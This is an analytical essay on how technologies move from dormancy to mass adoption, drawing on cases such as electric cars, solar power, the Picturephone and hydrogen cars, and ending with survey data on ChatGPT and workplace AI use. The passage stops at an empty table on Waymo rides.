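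As with Tesla and electric cars, the iPhone accounts for less of the smartphone takeoff than people often assume. Companies were already selling about 120 million smartphones a year in 2007, mostly Nokias and BlackBerrys. Sales grew 14% in 2008, 24% in 2009 and over 70% in 2010. The iPhone supplied about a sixth of the 2010 increase. Much of the rest came from Samsung, HTC, Motorola and others, which had begun making phones with Google's free Android software, many of them cheaper than the iPhone.

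This looks a lot like the pattern Agarwal and Bayus describe, in which sales jump after many firms have entered with improved products. The iPhone's influence was still greater than its share of sales, because most of the new phones copied its touch screen and app store.

### What marketing can and cannot do

In the threshold model, marketing can work by raising the highest price people are willing to pay. In the earlier example, where a product launches at ten times the median reservation price, half of buyers want it after about 15 years. If a campaign permanently raises everyone's reservation price by 10%, that point comes about eight months sooner. A 50% increase brings it forward by 2.7 years. Marketing can therefore make a real difference when a product's price is already close to what most people will pay, but it cannot close a tenfold gap.

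Studies of established brands typically find that a 1% increase in advertising raises sales by only around 0.1% in the short run. At that rate, doubling the advertising budget would increase sales by about 7%, compared with over 400% at an average takeoff. Advertising probably works better for new products, because people still have to hear about them, but its effect would have to be far larger to cause a jump of that size.

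Reducing doubt can have a bigger effect. Suppose a car is worth $30,000 to a buyer if its battery lasts and nothing if it doesn't, and the buyer thinks there is a 70% chance it will last. A buyer who simply weighs the odds will pay at most $21,000, but with a fully trusted battery warranty, the same buyer will pay up to $30,000. Cyrus McCormick sold his reapers with a written guarantee, and General Motors leased the EV1, so drivers did not have to worry about its resale value. A guarantee is expensive if the product keeps breaking, so this approach also works best for products that are already good.

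Marketing can also find the people for whom a product is already worth its price. The satellite phone company Iridium has both failed and succeeded at this. It launched in 1998 and spent roughly $180 million on advertising, aimed largely at business travellers. More than a million people enquired, but the handset cost about $3,000, calls cost several dollars a minute, and the phone did not work properly indoors. By the end of March 1999, Iridium had only about 10,000 subscribers, and it went bankrupt that August.

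About a hundred people asked about Iridium's satellite phone for every one who subscribed, so lack of awareness was clearly not the problem. Few business travellers needed the phone because ordinary mobile networks had spread to most of the cities they visited. New owners bought the system for about $25 million, after it had cost roughly $5 billion to build, and concentrated on customers with no alternative, such as armed forces, ships and remote work sites. They had about a million subscribers by 2018, and had used the original satellites for most of the time since the purchase.

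## How well can a takeoff be predicted?

Like Iridium, AT&T and Toyota prepared for mass markets that never appeared, AT&T for video phones and Toyota for hydrogen cars. Energy modellers made the opposite mistake and underestimated the growth of solar power for decades.

### Products that did not take off

In 1964 AT&T opened Picturephone booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, charging $16 to $27 for a three-minute video call. It launched a version for offices and homes in Pittsburgh in 1970. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones. By July 1974 it had five, according to AT&T's account in BizTech (2017).

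The Picturephone's picture took about 300 times as much bandwidth as its sound, which made the service expensive. Subscribers could see only people who also had a Picturephone, so in Pittsburgh they could make video calls to at most 32 others. But Noll, in *Anatomy of a failure*, concludes that neither technology nor cost was the main problem. Most people had little need to see the person they were talking to, and some preferred not to be seen.

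Noll's explanation has to fit the later spread of video calls on phones and laptops. If seeing the other person is worth only a few cents a minute, people will refuse to pay Picturephone prices but may well use video when it costs nothing extra. AT&T had been too optimistic about video calling, but *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, written after 2000, was too pessimistic in still describing it as "a niche product at best". *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* points out that one product is more likely to fail than its whole class, because the class fails only if every product in it does.

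Hydrogen cars are still on sale. They make electricity on board in a fuel cell and can refuel in minutes. Hyundai began producing one in 2013, and Toyota launched the Mirai in 2014. Worldwide sales of fuel-cell vehicles peaked at 20,704 in 2022 and fell to 12,866 in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Hydrogen Vehicle Sales Down 11.2% Year-on-Year in Q1* (2025).

Worldwide sales of hydrogen vehicles recovered to 16,011 in 2025, but 7,797 of those were Chinese commercial vehicles, according to electrive's *Global H₂ vehicle sales rise by nearly 25%* (2026). Hyundai, Toyota and Honda together sold about 8,200, compared with over 20 million electric cars sold that year. SNE Research (2026) attributes the growth to a new Hyundai model and a December rush in China to beat tax and subsidy deadlines. Sales fell by 23% in Europe and by more than 37% in both the United States and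 Japan. In the first quarter of 2026, worldwide sales were 2,602, about a fifth more than a year earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hydrogen Vehicle Market Up 20.6% Year-on-Year in Q1*.

Many owners of electric cars can charge them at home, but a hydrogen car is useless without a filling station nearby. Japan has 149 stations, fewer than half the 320 it planned, according to 32cars.ru's *Hydrogen vehicle sales plummet in Japan due to station shortages* (2026). Cheaper batteries also gave electric cars a longer range, which removed much of hydrogen's advantage. Toyota sold fewer fuel-cell vehicles in 2025 than in 2016, according to Argus (2026).

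3D televisions would have passed most tests for a takeoff. Manufacturers launched them widely in 2010, soon after the 3D film *Avatar* became a hit, and sales rose from about 2 million that year to 24 million in 2011 and 41 million in 2012. But many buyers just wanted a good television, and the good ones included 3D. Watching in 3D usually required special glasses, and there was little 3D programming. Broadcasters soon closed their 3D channels, and the last big manufacturers dropped the feature in 2017.

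Virtual reality headsets are harder to classify. Nintendo's Virtual Boy failed in 1995. Better headsets arrived in 2016, and Meta's Quest 2, launched in 2020 at $299, sold far more than any earlier model. Worldwide sales then fell in 2022 and 2023 and were still below 10 million in 2024. Headsets are uncomfortable to wear for long and make some people feel sick, and few uses other than games have caught on. It is still unclear whether the technology has failed or is in a temporary slump.

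### Slumps after a takeoff

Temporary slumps are very common. Marketing researchers use the term "saddle" for a slump in which sales fall sharply for several years after taking off, then gradually return to their earlier peak. In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis looked for saddles in the sales of ten products, such as dishwashers, video recorders and personal computers, across 19 countries. They counted a slump only if sales fell for at least two years in a row and dropped at least 10% below the peak.

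Of the 156 cases in which a product had taken off in a country, 148 had such a slump. On average, the slump began about nine years after takeoff, when around 30% of households owned the product. Sales fell by 29% and took eight years to recover. For household appliances, slumps tended to start during recessions. For electronics, they tended to start at about the same level of ownership in different countries, which may mean that enthusiasts had already bought the product but it didn't yet appeal to everyone else. Slumps in both groups were more likely when the technology was changing quickly, perhaps because people waited for a better version.

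If a product has already reached a mass market, falling sales are therefore weak evidence that it has failed. Sales returned to their old peak in 120 of the 148 cases. But the researchers deliberately left out products that never took off, so these figures are little help in judging virtual reality, which may not have had a real takeoff yet. Some slumps are also permanent. DVD player sales had recovered in only one of the ten countries where they had slumped.

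Chandrasekaran and Tellis's model predicted the start of a slump to within 2.4 years on average, and they report an average error of about 2 years for Golder and Tellis's takeoff model. But the slump model's test was easier than real forecasting. For each year it covered, the model used data such as that year's patents, which a forecaster would not have had in advance. The researchers also tested it only on products that did have a slump, so it did not have to predict whether one would happen.

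### Is a product that has been dormant for decades due for a takeoff?

The same selection problem affects conclusions about dormancy. Many successful technologies were dormant for decades, but so were plenty of failures, and looking only at the successes can make a long dormancy seem like a stage on the way to success.

Suppose 1,000 new products go on sale, and 200 of them will eventually take off. (All the numbers in this example are made up for illustration.) Twenty years later, 150 of the 200 have taken off and 50 are still dormant. Companies have withdrawn half of the 800 failures, which leaves 400 on sale. By Bayes' rule,

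P(eventual takeoff | dormant for 20 years) = (0.2 × 0.25)/(0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 11%

At launch, each product had a 20% chance of eventually taking off. Of the 450 still dormant, 50 will eventually do so, or about 11%, so the long wait has made takeoff less likely. If half of those 50 take off in the next five years, the chance that a given dormant product will take off in that time is 25 in 450, or less than 6%.

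Other evidence can change the estimate much more. Suppose 20 of those 25 products, but only 40 of the other 425, are already priced close to what most buyers would pay. A forecaster who learns that a product is priced this way should raise the estimate from 6% to 33%, because 20 of the 60 products priced this way are about to take off.

Even when a technology is certain to succeed, how long it has been dormant is a poor guide to when it will take off. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Anadon, 2018) reports early phases that lasted from 4 years for a method of refining oil to 85 years for stationary steam engines. It found that technologies got through this phase faster if they could replace an existing technology without new infrastructure, and that this mattered more than price.

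### Forecasts of electric car sales

The forecasts below are a mixture of predictions, company plans and official goals. Shares for the whole world include plug-in hybrids.

| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| J.B. Straubel of Tesla: well over a quarter of new US cars could be plug-ins within 10 years | 2008 | under 2% in 2018 |
| Chrysler: 500,000 of its electric cars on the road by 2013 | 2009 | practically none |
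| Elon Musk: Tesla could sell a million cars a year in 10 years | 2009 | it did so in 2022 |
| Carlos Ghosn, head of Nissan and Renault: 10% of world car sales by 2020 | around 2009 | 4% in 2020, 14% in 2022 |
| US government: a million electric cars on American roads by 2015 | 2011 | about 400,000 in 2015, a million in 2018 |
| UBS, an investment bank: 20% of world car sales by 2025 | 2021 | 25% |
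| IEA: under 25% of world car sales by 2030, under existing policies | 2022 | 25% in 2025 |

The first three forecasts are not a fair sample, because they come from Vice's *Experts Predicted All Cars Would Be Hybrid by 2020*, which collected forecasts that had gone wrong. People with electric cars to sell also had a reason to sound optimistic, and Chrysler announced its plan while it was seeking a government rescue.

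Some of these forecasts were closer on timing than on market share. Ghosn's figure for 2020 was two and a half times too high, but the market passed 10% only two years later. When sales are growing by 40% or 50% a year, a small error in the date produces a large error in the share. A two-year error still matters to a carmaker deciding when to build a factory, because it could wait that long for customers.

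The later forecasts were too low. In 2021, the BBC's *Why electric cars will take over sooner than you think* reported the UBS forecast as bold, but it turned out slightly too low. The IEA put its figure for 2030 below 25% in 2022, then raised it to 35% a year later.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. One was that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. People called this pessimistic, but battery-electric cars made up less than 8.5% of US sales in 2025. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) considers the prediction safe and calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". The same prediction would have failed in China, where electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up almost 55% of sales in 2025.

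Brooks was also sceptical about self-driving cars. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions by industry executives, mostly from around 2017. By his count, 18 of them had passed their deadlines and none had come true. He thinks his own predictions have held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall.

That record is less impressive than it sounds, because many of his predictions are only that something will not happen before a certain year. Such a prediction is still right if the event comes decades late or never happens, so someone who doubted everything could get an excellent score.

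His scoring can also be disputed. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service. He does not count the prediction as a miss, partly because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck.

Brooks admits he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Its total flights rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 at the start of 2026, which is growth of 38% a year. Expecting delays gives good forecasts for most technologies, but not for the few that grow this fast.

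### Solar power

Solar power had one of the longest runs of forecasts that were too low. Its first practical use was on the American satellite Vanguard I in 1958. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the price of a watt of solar capacity in 1956 at $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. Satellite builders could afford this because they needed little power and had few other sources that would last for years.

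As solar cells got cheaper, they came to be used far from the grid, on navigation buoys and offshore platforms for example, and in pocket calculators, which needed very little power. Rooftop panels on houses needed subsidies. Japan began paying part of the cost in 1994, and in 2000 Germany guaranteed owners a high price for their electricity for 20 years. The demand from these programmes gave Chinese companies a reason to build large factories. By 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 a watt, less than a two-thousandth of the 1956 price.

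Solar power was therefore sold to a series of buyers, each willing to pay less than the last. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the energy it supplied grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. On a logistic curve, this means a k of about 0.36, close to the figure for electric cars. Solar power seemed to arrive suddenly in the 2010s mostly because it had started from almost nothing.

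Most energy modellers expected this progress to slow down. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline cuts the cost by 23%, while a 15% decline cuts it by 80%.

Many models underestimated solar partly because they included a minimum cost and a limit on how quickly countries could install it. Modellers added these limits to stop their models from producing implausibly fast growth. The limits could only make solar look more expensive and slower to spread, so the errors all went in the same direction. Real costs repeatedly fell below the supposed minimum. The IEA's main scenarios also repeatedly underestimated solar, showing yearly installations levelling off while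 actual installations kept rising.

Extending the growth trend also gave inaccurate forecasts. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while an optimistic IEA scenario had it supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The trend forecast was therefore much too high, but solar will probably pass the IEA's 16% well before 2050.

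### Asking experts

Experts have made large forecasting errors. An IBM report, for which 125 car industry executives were interviewed in 2008, predicted that every new car in 2020 would be a hybrid, but only about 3% of new cars in the United States were. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were about a third of the actual costs. They suggest that experts may go wrong because they share the same information, follow each other or have a stake in the outcome.

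Some experts have forecast electric car sales well. The transport researcher Dan Sperling said in 2008 that 10% was probably the most Nissan could expect battery cars to contribute to its sales by 2020, and Vice describes him as one of the few people who got the future right. But Vice picked him out after the results were in, when somebody was bound to look good. Around 2021, Sperling predicted that US electric car sales would not move much before 2026 and would then take off. He was roughly right about the period before 2026, but there was little sign of a takeoff by the middle of that year, when Brooks noted that many manufacturers had cut production.

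### Extending the sales curve

The simplest alternative to asking experts is to fit an S-curve to past sales and extend it. This works badly early on, because the first part of the curve contains almost no information about the level at which it will flatten.

Electric cars can serve as a test. The table shows three logistic curves fitted to their share of world car sales from 2012 to 2018, each with a different assumed ceiling.

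| Assumed ceiling | Curve's value for 2018 (actual 2.4%) | Forecast for 2025 (actual 25%) | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 9% | 10% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 18% | 28% |
| 100% | 2.2% | 28% | 75% |

Until 2018 the three curves are never more than about 0.06 percentage points apart, which is less than the rounding in the data. The sales figures up to then fit both the view that electric cars would remain a niche product and the view that they would replace petrol cars. The highest curve came closest for 2025, but nobody could have chosen it from those figures alone.

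Sales can also give very little warning of a takeoff. In the earlier threshold example with similar buyers, five years before half of people wanted the product, only 0.6% did. A forecaster who looked at the price would have had much more warning.

### Extending the cost curve

Costs are more predictable than sales, and researchers have tested forecasts of them more thoroughly. Farmer and Lafond assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock:

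log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Shocks add up over time, so a forecast gets less reliable the further ahead it looks. The trend itself is also uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of years. The variance of the forecast error therefore grows roughly in proportion to

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

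where K is the typical size of a shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the data.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) tests a formula for how errors in cost forecasts grow with time. It uses historical data to make over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the six most recent years of data available at its starting date. The errors grew much as the formula predicts, after allowing for the tendency of years of fast or slow cost decline to come in runs. Beyond about 11 years ahead, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast.

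For solar modules, with 33 yearly changes to learn from, their method gives these forecasts from 2013, in 2013 dollars per watt:

| Year | Central forecast | Range with a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31–$0.80 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15–$0.62 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–$0.42 |

Even with this much data, the price of solar modules ten years ahead could easily be half or double the central forecast. The forecast included about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024 they were selling for around $0.10 a watt, already below the central forecast for 2030.

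A modest error in forecasting a new technology's cost can mean a large error in forecasting when it will become cheaper than an old one. Farmer and Lafond consider a rival that costs a third as much as solar and never gets cheaper. With the cost of solar falling by about 10% a year, the central forecast is that solar will match the rival's price in 11 years. If the rival's price stays exactly the same, their formula implies about a 10% chance that solar matches it within 5 years and about a 22% chance that solar is still more expensive after 20 years.

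Way and colleagues tested a similar method based on Wright's law, and most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within its 95% ranges. They also cite a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs, made with a simpler version of Wright's law, that was far more accurate than any projection by the IEA or the modelling teams at the time. But their own tests used the actual later production figures. A real forecaster would have to predict production as well, which for a dormant product means predicting the takeoff. A plain time trend doesn't need production figures, but it is not much of a check on the result, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that the two methods usually have errors of similar size.

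A cost forecast also does not include the price at which people will start buying. For electricity that price is fairly clear, because solar power does much the same job as coal power while the sun is shining. But for electric cars, price parity was a poor guide to sales, so even a forecaster who had known the exact price of batteries in 2025 could have got a country's sales badly wrong.

The tests also leave out technologies that stopped improving or never started. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear fall in cost, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. In the early 1960s, when nuclear power stations and solar cells were both new, a forecaster would have had only a few years of data to predict that solar would get cheaper and nuclear would not.

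## Has AI already passed from dormancy to wide use?

Neural networks date from about the same time as the first nuclear power stations and solar cells, and their early record was even less useful for forecasting. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated one called the perceptron, which learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The US Navy, which had paid for the work, expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious.

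For the next fifty years, neural networks had only niche uses. The best known was reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques, and by the late 1990s one system read over 10% of all American cheques. Researchers had worked out most of the training method by then, but they lacked computing power and large collections of examples. Video gamers paid for the fast graphics chips that later provided the computing power, much as phone and laptop makers paid for the lithium-ion battery, and the web supplied millions of photographs to use as examples. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

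Within about five years, technology companies were using neural networks for photo search, speech recognition and translation. Hundreds of millions of people used them daily, mostly without knowing it. So neural networks had passed from dormancy to wide use as a hidden component well before ChatGPT, but there was still no mass market for an AI product that people chose to use for its own sake.

### How much of ChatGPT's success was packaging?

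In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to software developers, who at first had to join a waiting list. GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers built several hundred products with it, including tools for writing advertising copy, but few people outside the industry had heard of GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. If the dormancy began in June 2020, it lasted about two and a half years, compared with an average of six for the post-war household products that Golder and Tellis studied.

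The model had improved in the meantime. GPT-3 tended to continue a text rather than respond to it, so it might follow a question with more questions. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced versions trained further using people's rankings of different answers. OpenAI's testers preferred a small model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT ran on a later model, GPT-3.5, with extra training on conversations.

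ChatGPT changed the interface less than people often suppose. Developers could already type text into a web page and see GPT-3 continue it. ChatGPT turned this into a conversation, so people could ask follow-up questions in ordinary language.

The price fell to zero, but it was already low. After a cut in September 2022, GPT-3 cost about two cents for 750 words. The bigger change was probably that people no longer had to enter a credit card number or learn how OpenAI charged for text.

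OpenAI did little to publicise the launch of ChatGPT beyond a blog post that called it a research preview. Users spread the word by sharing screenshots. OpenAI wrote in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) that it was "shocked" by how quickly people took it up.

Chatbots evidently needed both a good model and good packaging to catch on. Researchers who built ChatGPT said in 2023 that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year before it came out, which suggests that packaging made a large difference. Meta had already offered Americans a free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022, with a simple chat page and plenty of press coverage. Its underlying model was as large as GPT-3, but its answers were often poor, and it never caught on.

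Packaging therefore probably explains why use jumped in November 2022 rather than at the start of that year. It can't explain much more, because a free chatbot built on the 2020 version of GPT-3 would probably have failed to gain wide use, as BlenderBot did.

### How many people use AI?

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users a year after its launch and more than 800 million by October 2025. Growth then slowed. According to CTV News, OpenAI reported 900 million in late February 2026 and passed a billion active users at the end of July. The Information reported that ChatGPT was approaching a billion seven months after OpenAI's target date for reaching it. Press.pl's *OpenAI* reports that by late September OpenAI put the number at about 1.2 billion a week. That is roughly a fifth of the world's internet users.

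Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, up from 950 million in July (EconoTimes, *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users*, 2026). In October its parent company, Alphabet, again gave the figure as a billion, a gain of 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). This total cannot be added to ChatGPT's, because many people use both products. The two are also not directly comparable, because Gemini's users are counted monthly and ChatGPT's usually weekly, so most weekly counts miss someone who opens ChatGPT once a month.

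Few of these people pay. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers when it had 900 million weekly users, or between 5% and 6%.

### Trying AI, using it regularly and reorganising work around it

User counts combine people who use AI all day with people who asked it one question, and surveys separate the two groups better. In the United States, 62% of adults under 65 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day. Daily users are therefore about 15% of adults.

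Use at work is lower. In a quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of American workers who said they used generative AI for their job rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). A larger survey of employees in February 2026 put the share at 50%, but only 28% used AI at least a few times a week, including 13% who used it daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*).

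The St. Louis Fed article breaks down AI use by occupation and task, based on nearly 14,000 workers. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. It is most common among computer and information research scientists, at 87%, and least common among animal caretakers, at 5%. But among the people who perform a given task, the share who use AI for it exceeds 50% in fewer than 3% of tasks and never exceeds 70%. So even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

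Two people doing the same work often differ in whether they use AI, and their age, sex and education explain little of the difference. Experience seems to matter more. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which could be because they learned where it helps or because people who found little use for it gave up sooner.

### How many firms use AI?

Surveys of AI use by firms can differ widely depending on what they count. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the results of the broader question at 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the survey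 covering 21 September to 4 October 2026.

AI use is more common in large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates that, on a recent average, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. Willison also notes that later figures may not be comparable, because the Census Bureau's survey changed its wording on 19 October 2026 in response to an executive order. It now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

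Other surveys give much higher numbers. In late 2025, when the Census figure was about 18%, the estimate from a survey of senior managers was 78%. Much of the gap exists because the second survey weights each firm by its number of employees. According to TechInformed, firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers. If every larger firm used AI and no smaller one did, the adoption rate would be 5% unweighted and 73% weighted by employees.

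Even a firm that uses AI may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In that survey, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Similarly, 95.7% of firms in a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026 said AI had not affected their total employment (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

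Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure how many large American companies have built AI into their operations. They extracted the paragraphs about AI from each company's annual report and had a language model score them from 1 to 5. A company scores 1 if it gives no evidence of using AI, 3 if AI is part of particular products or processes, and 4 if it expects definite financial results from AI it already uses. It scores 5 if AI is central to its strategy and is used throughout its operations.

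In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Technology companies made up about two thirds of those scoring 5, which implies that only around 4% of other large companies scored 5.

These scores may understate AI use at companies that don't mention it to investors, and may overstate how much companies have reorganised their work, because a company can score 5 by selling AI. All of the seven largest technology companies except Apple have scored 5 since 2023. They include Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and Meta, which was using AI to choose posts and advertisements long before ChatGPT.

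AI is no longer dormant at work or at home, by the definition used for electric cars. Few organisations outside the technology industry have yet reorganised their work around it.

### Has AI spread faster than computers and the internet?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare technologies by counting the years since each one's "first usable product". They start personal computers in 1977, when the first mass-market models appeared, and the internet in 1995, when it opened fully to business. For AI they choose GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019. The last row of this table starts AI at ChatGPT instead:

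| Technology | Start | Share of US workers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 37% after 12, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 16% after 2 years, 26% after 5, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI, from GPT-2 | 2019 | 33% after 5.5 years, 45% after 7 |
| Generative AI, from ChatGPT | 2022 | 33% after 1.7 years, 45% after 3.5 |

AI has spread about as fast as the internet if we count from GPT-2's release, and nearly twice as fast if we count from ChatGPT's.

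GPT-2 is an odd choice for a first usable product. OpenAI did not sell it, and at first released only a small version because it worried about misuse. The people who tried it were mostly researchers and hobbyists. But counting AI from ChatGPT and computers from 1977 would unfairly favor AI, since the computers of 1977 were far from a mass success. Esposito and Zhang treat the IBM PC of 1981 as the computer's equivalent of ChatGPT. Counting from 1981, computers took three years to reach 25% of workers and 12 years to reach 46%, so AI is still well ahead.

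The choice of starting date matters less if the comparison uses k, the steepness of the logistic curve, which depends only on how fast the share rises between two surveys. For workers' use, the figures above imply:

- about 0.10 a year for computers from 1984 to 1993
- about 0.33 for the internet from 1997 to 2001
- about 0.29 for generative AI from mid-2024 to mid-2026.

On this measure, AI has recently spread about three times as fast as computers did and slightly slower than the internet. ChatGPT gained its early lead almost entirely before the first of these surveys, when the share of workers using AI rose from close to zero to a third in under two years.

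Much of AI's early speed was possible because people already had the devices and internet connections they needed to use it. An office worker in 1984 could use a computer only if the employer had bought one, while an office worker in 2022 could open ChatGPT in a browser. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes AI's fast adoption partly to the fact that it runs on existing digital infrastructure and requires no special training. (Appel, McCrory and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells AI.) AI's fast spread therefore depended partly on the earlier, slow spread of computers, phones and broadband.

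Comparing ChatGPT with other online services removes some of this advantage. Facebook needed 8.5 years to gain its first billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. But far fewer people were online then, so a billion was about 40% of all internet users. An existing audience can also make sign-ups nearly useless as a measure of adoption. In July 2023 Meta's social network Threads gained 100 million accounts in five days, far faster than ChatGPT, because anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps.

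The surveys also measure different kinds of use. Someone who used a computer at work in 1984 probably had a job that required it. Many of the 45% who use AI for work use it less than once a week, and might hardly notice if they lost access to it.

### Is there a capability overhang?

OpenAI thinks people are using far too little of what AI can do. In January 2026 it published *Ending the Capability Overhang*, which defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. The report recommends closing the gap through training, education and partnerships with governments.

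To measure the gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while working through a problem before answering. Harder questions usually need more of them. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, the user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical Plus user. OpenAI also reported that 19% of active users at companies that pay for ChatGPT had never used its data analysis feature, and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

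This ratio measures inequality among users and does not account for what AI can do. If OpenAI released a much better model and nobody changed their habits, the overhang as defined would grow, but the ratio would still be seven. It would also stay at seven if everyone doubled their use. Some gap would exist even if everyone used AI as much as was worthwhile, because a programmer has more hard questions than a shop assistant. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy and argues that the true gap is larger, partly because the figures leave out its most advanced users.

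OpenAI also has an interest in the conclusion. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI, and that token counts do not show that anyone became more productive. The people who never used data analysis may have no data to analyse. The report does mention a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work is better suited to AI would both use those features more and save more time.

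The technology analyst Benedict Evans looks at similar figures and blames the product. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans notes that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day on average. Evans calls this use "a mile wide but an inch deep" and suggests that talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks product-market fit, meaning it doesn't yet suit what most people need. If people can't think of anything to ask it on an ordinary day, a better model may not help. In slides from May, Evans (2026) calls chat a "terrible" way to use AI and expects general use to depend on apps built for particular purposes.

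The message count is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT was growing quickly in 2025 and many users joined partway through the year. People can also get a lot out of using ChatGPT only twice a week, for example for help with a contract and a medical letter.

OpenAI and Evans agree that most people use AI much less than they could. In terms of the threshold model, OpenAI thinks people underestimate what AI is worth to them, while Evans thinks it isn't yet worth much to them, given the effort of working out what to ask and how. The finding that experienced users apply AI to more tasks gives OpenAI some support. But millions of people began using language models when ChatGPT offered nearly the same technology in a more convenient form, which supports Evans. Usage figures alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict many light users and a few heavy ones.

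### Self-driving taxis

Self-driving taxis also rely on neural networks, but their history looks more like the electric car's than ChatGPT's. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2018 Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet, enough for about a million trips a day. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million self-driving taxis on the road the next year. These were typical of the deadlines on Rodney Brooks's list that executives set and missed.

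Several years of small pilots followed. Waymo launched a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with a human safety driver on board, and opened it to the public without drivers in October 2020. Some rivals gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise lost its permits in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service a year later.

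Waymo's paid rides then grew quickly:

| Date | Rides per week |
|---|---|
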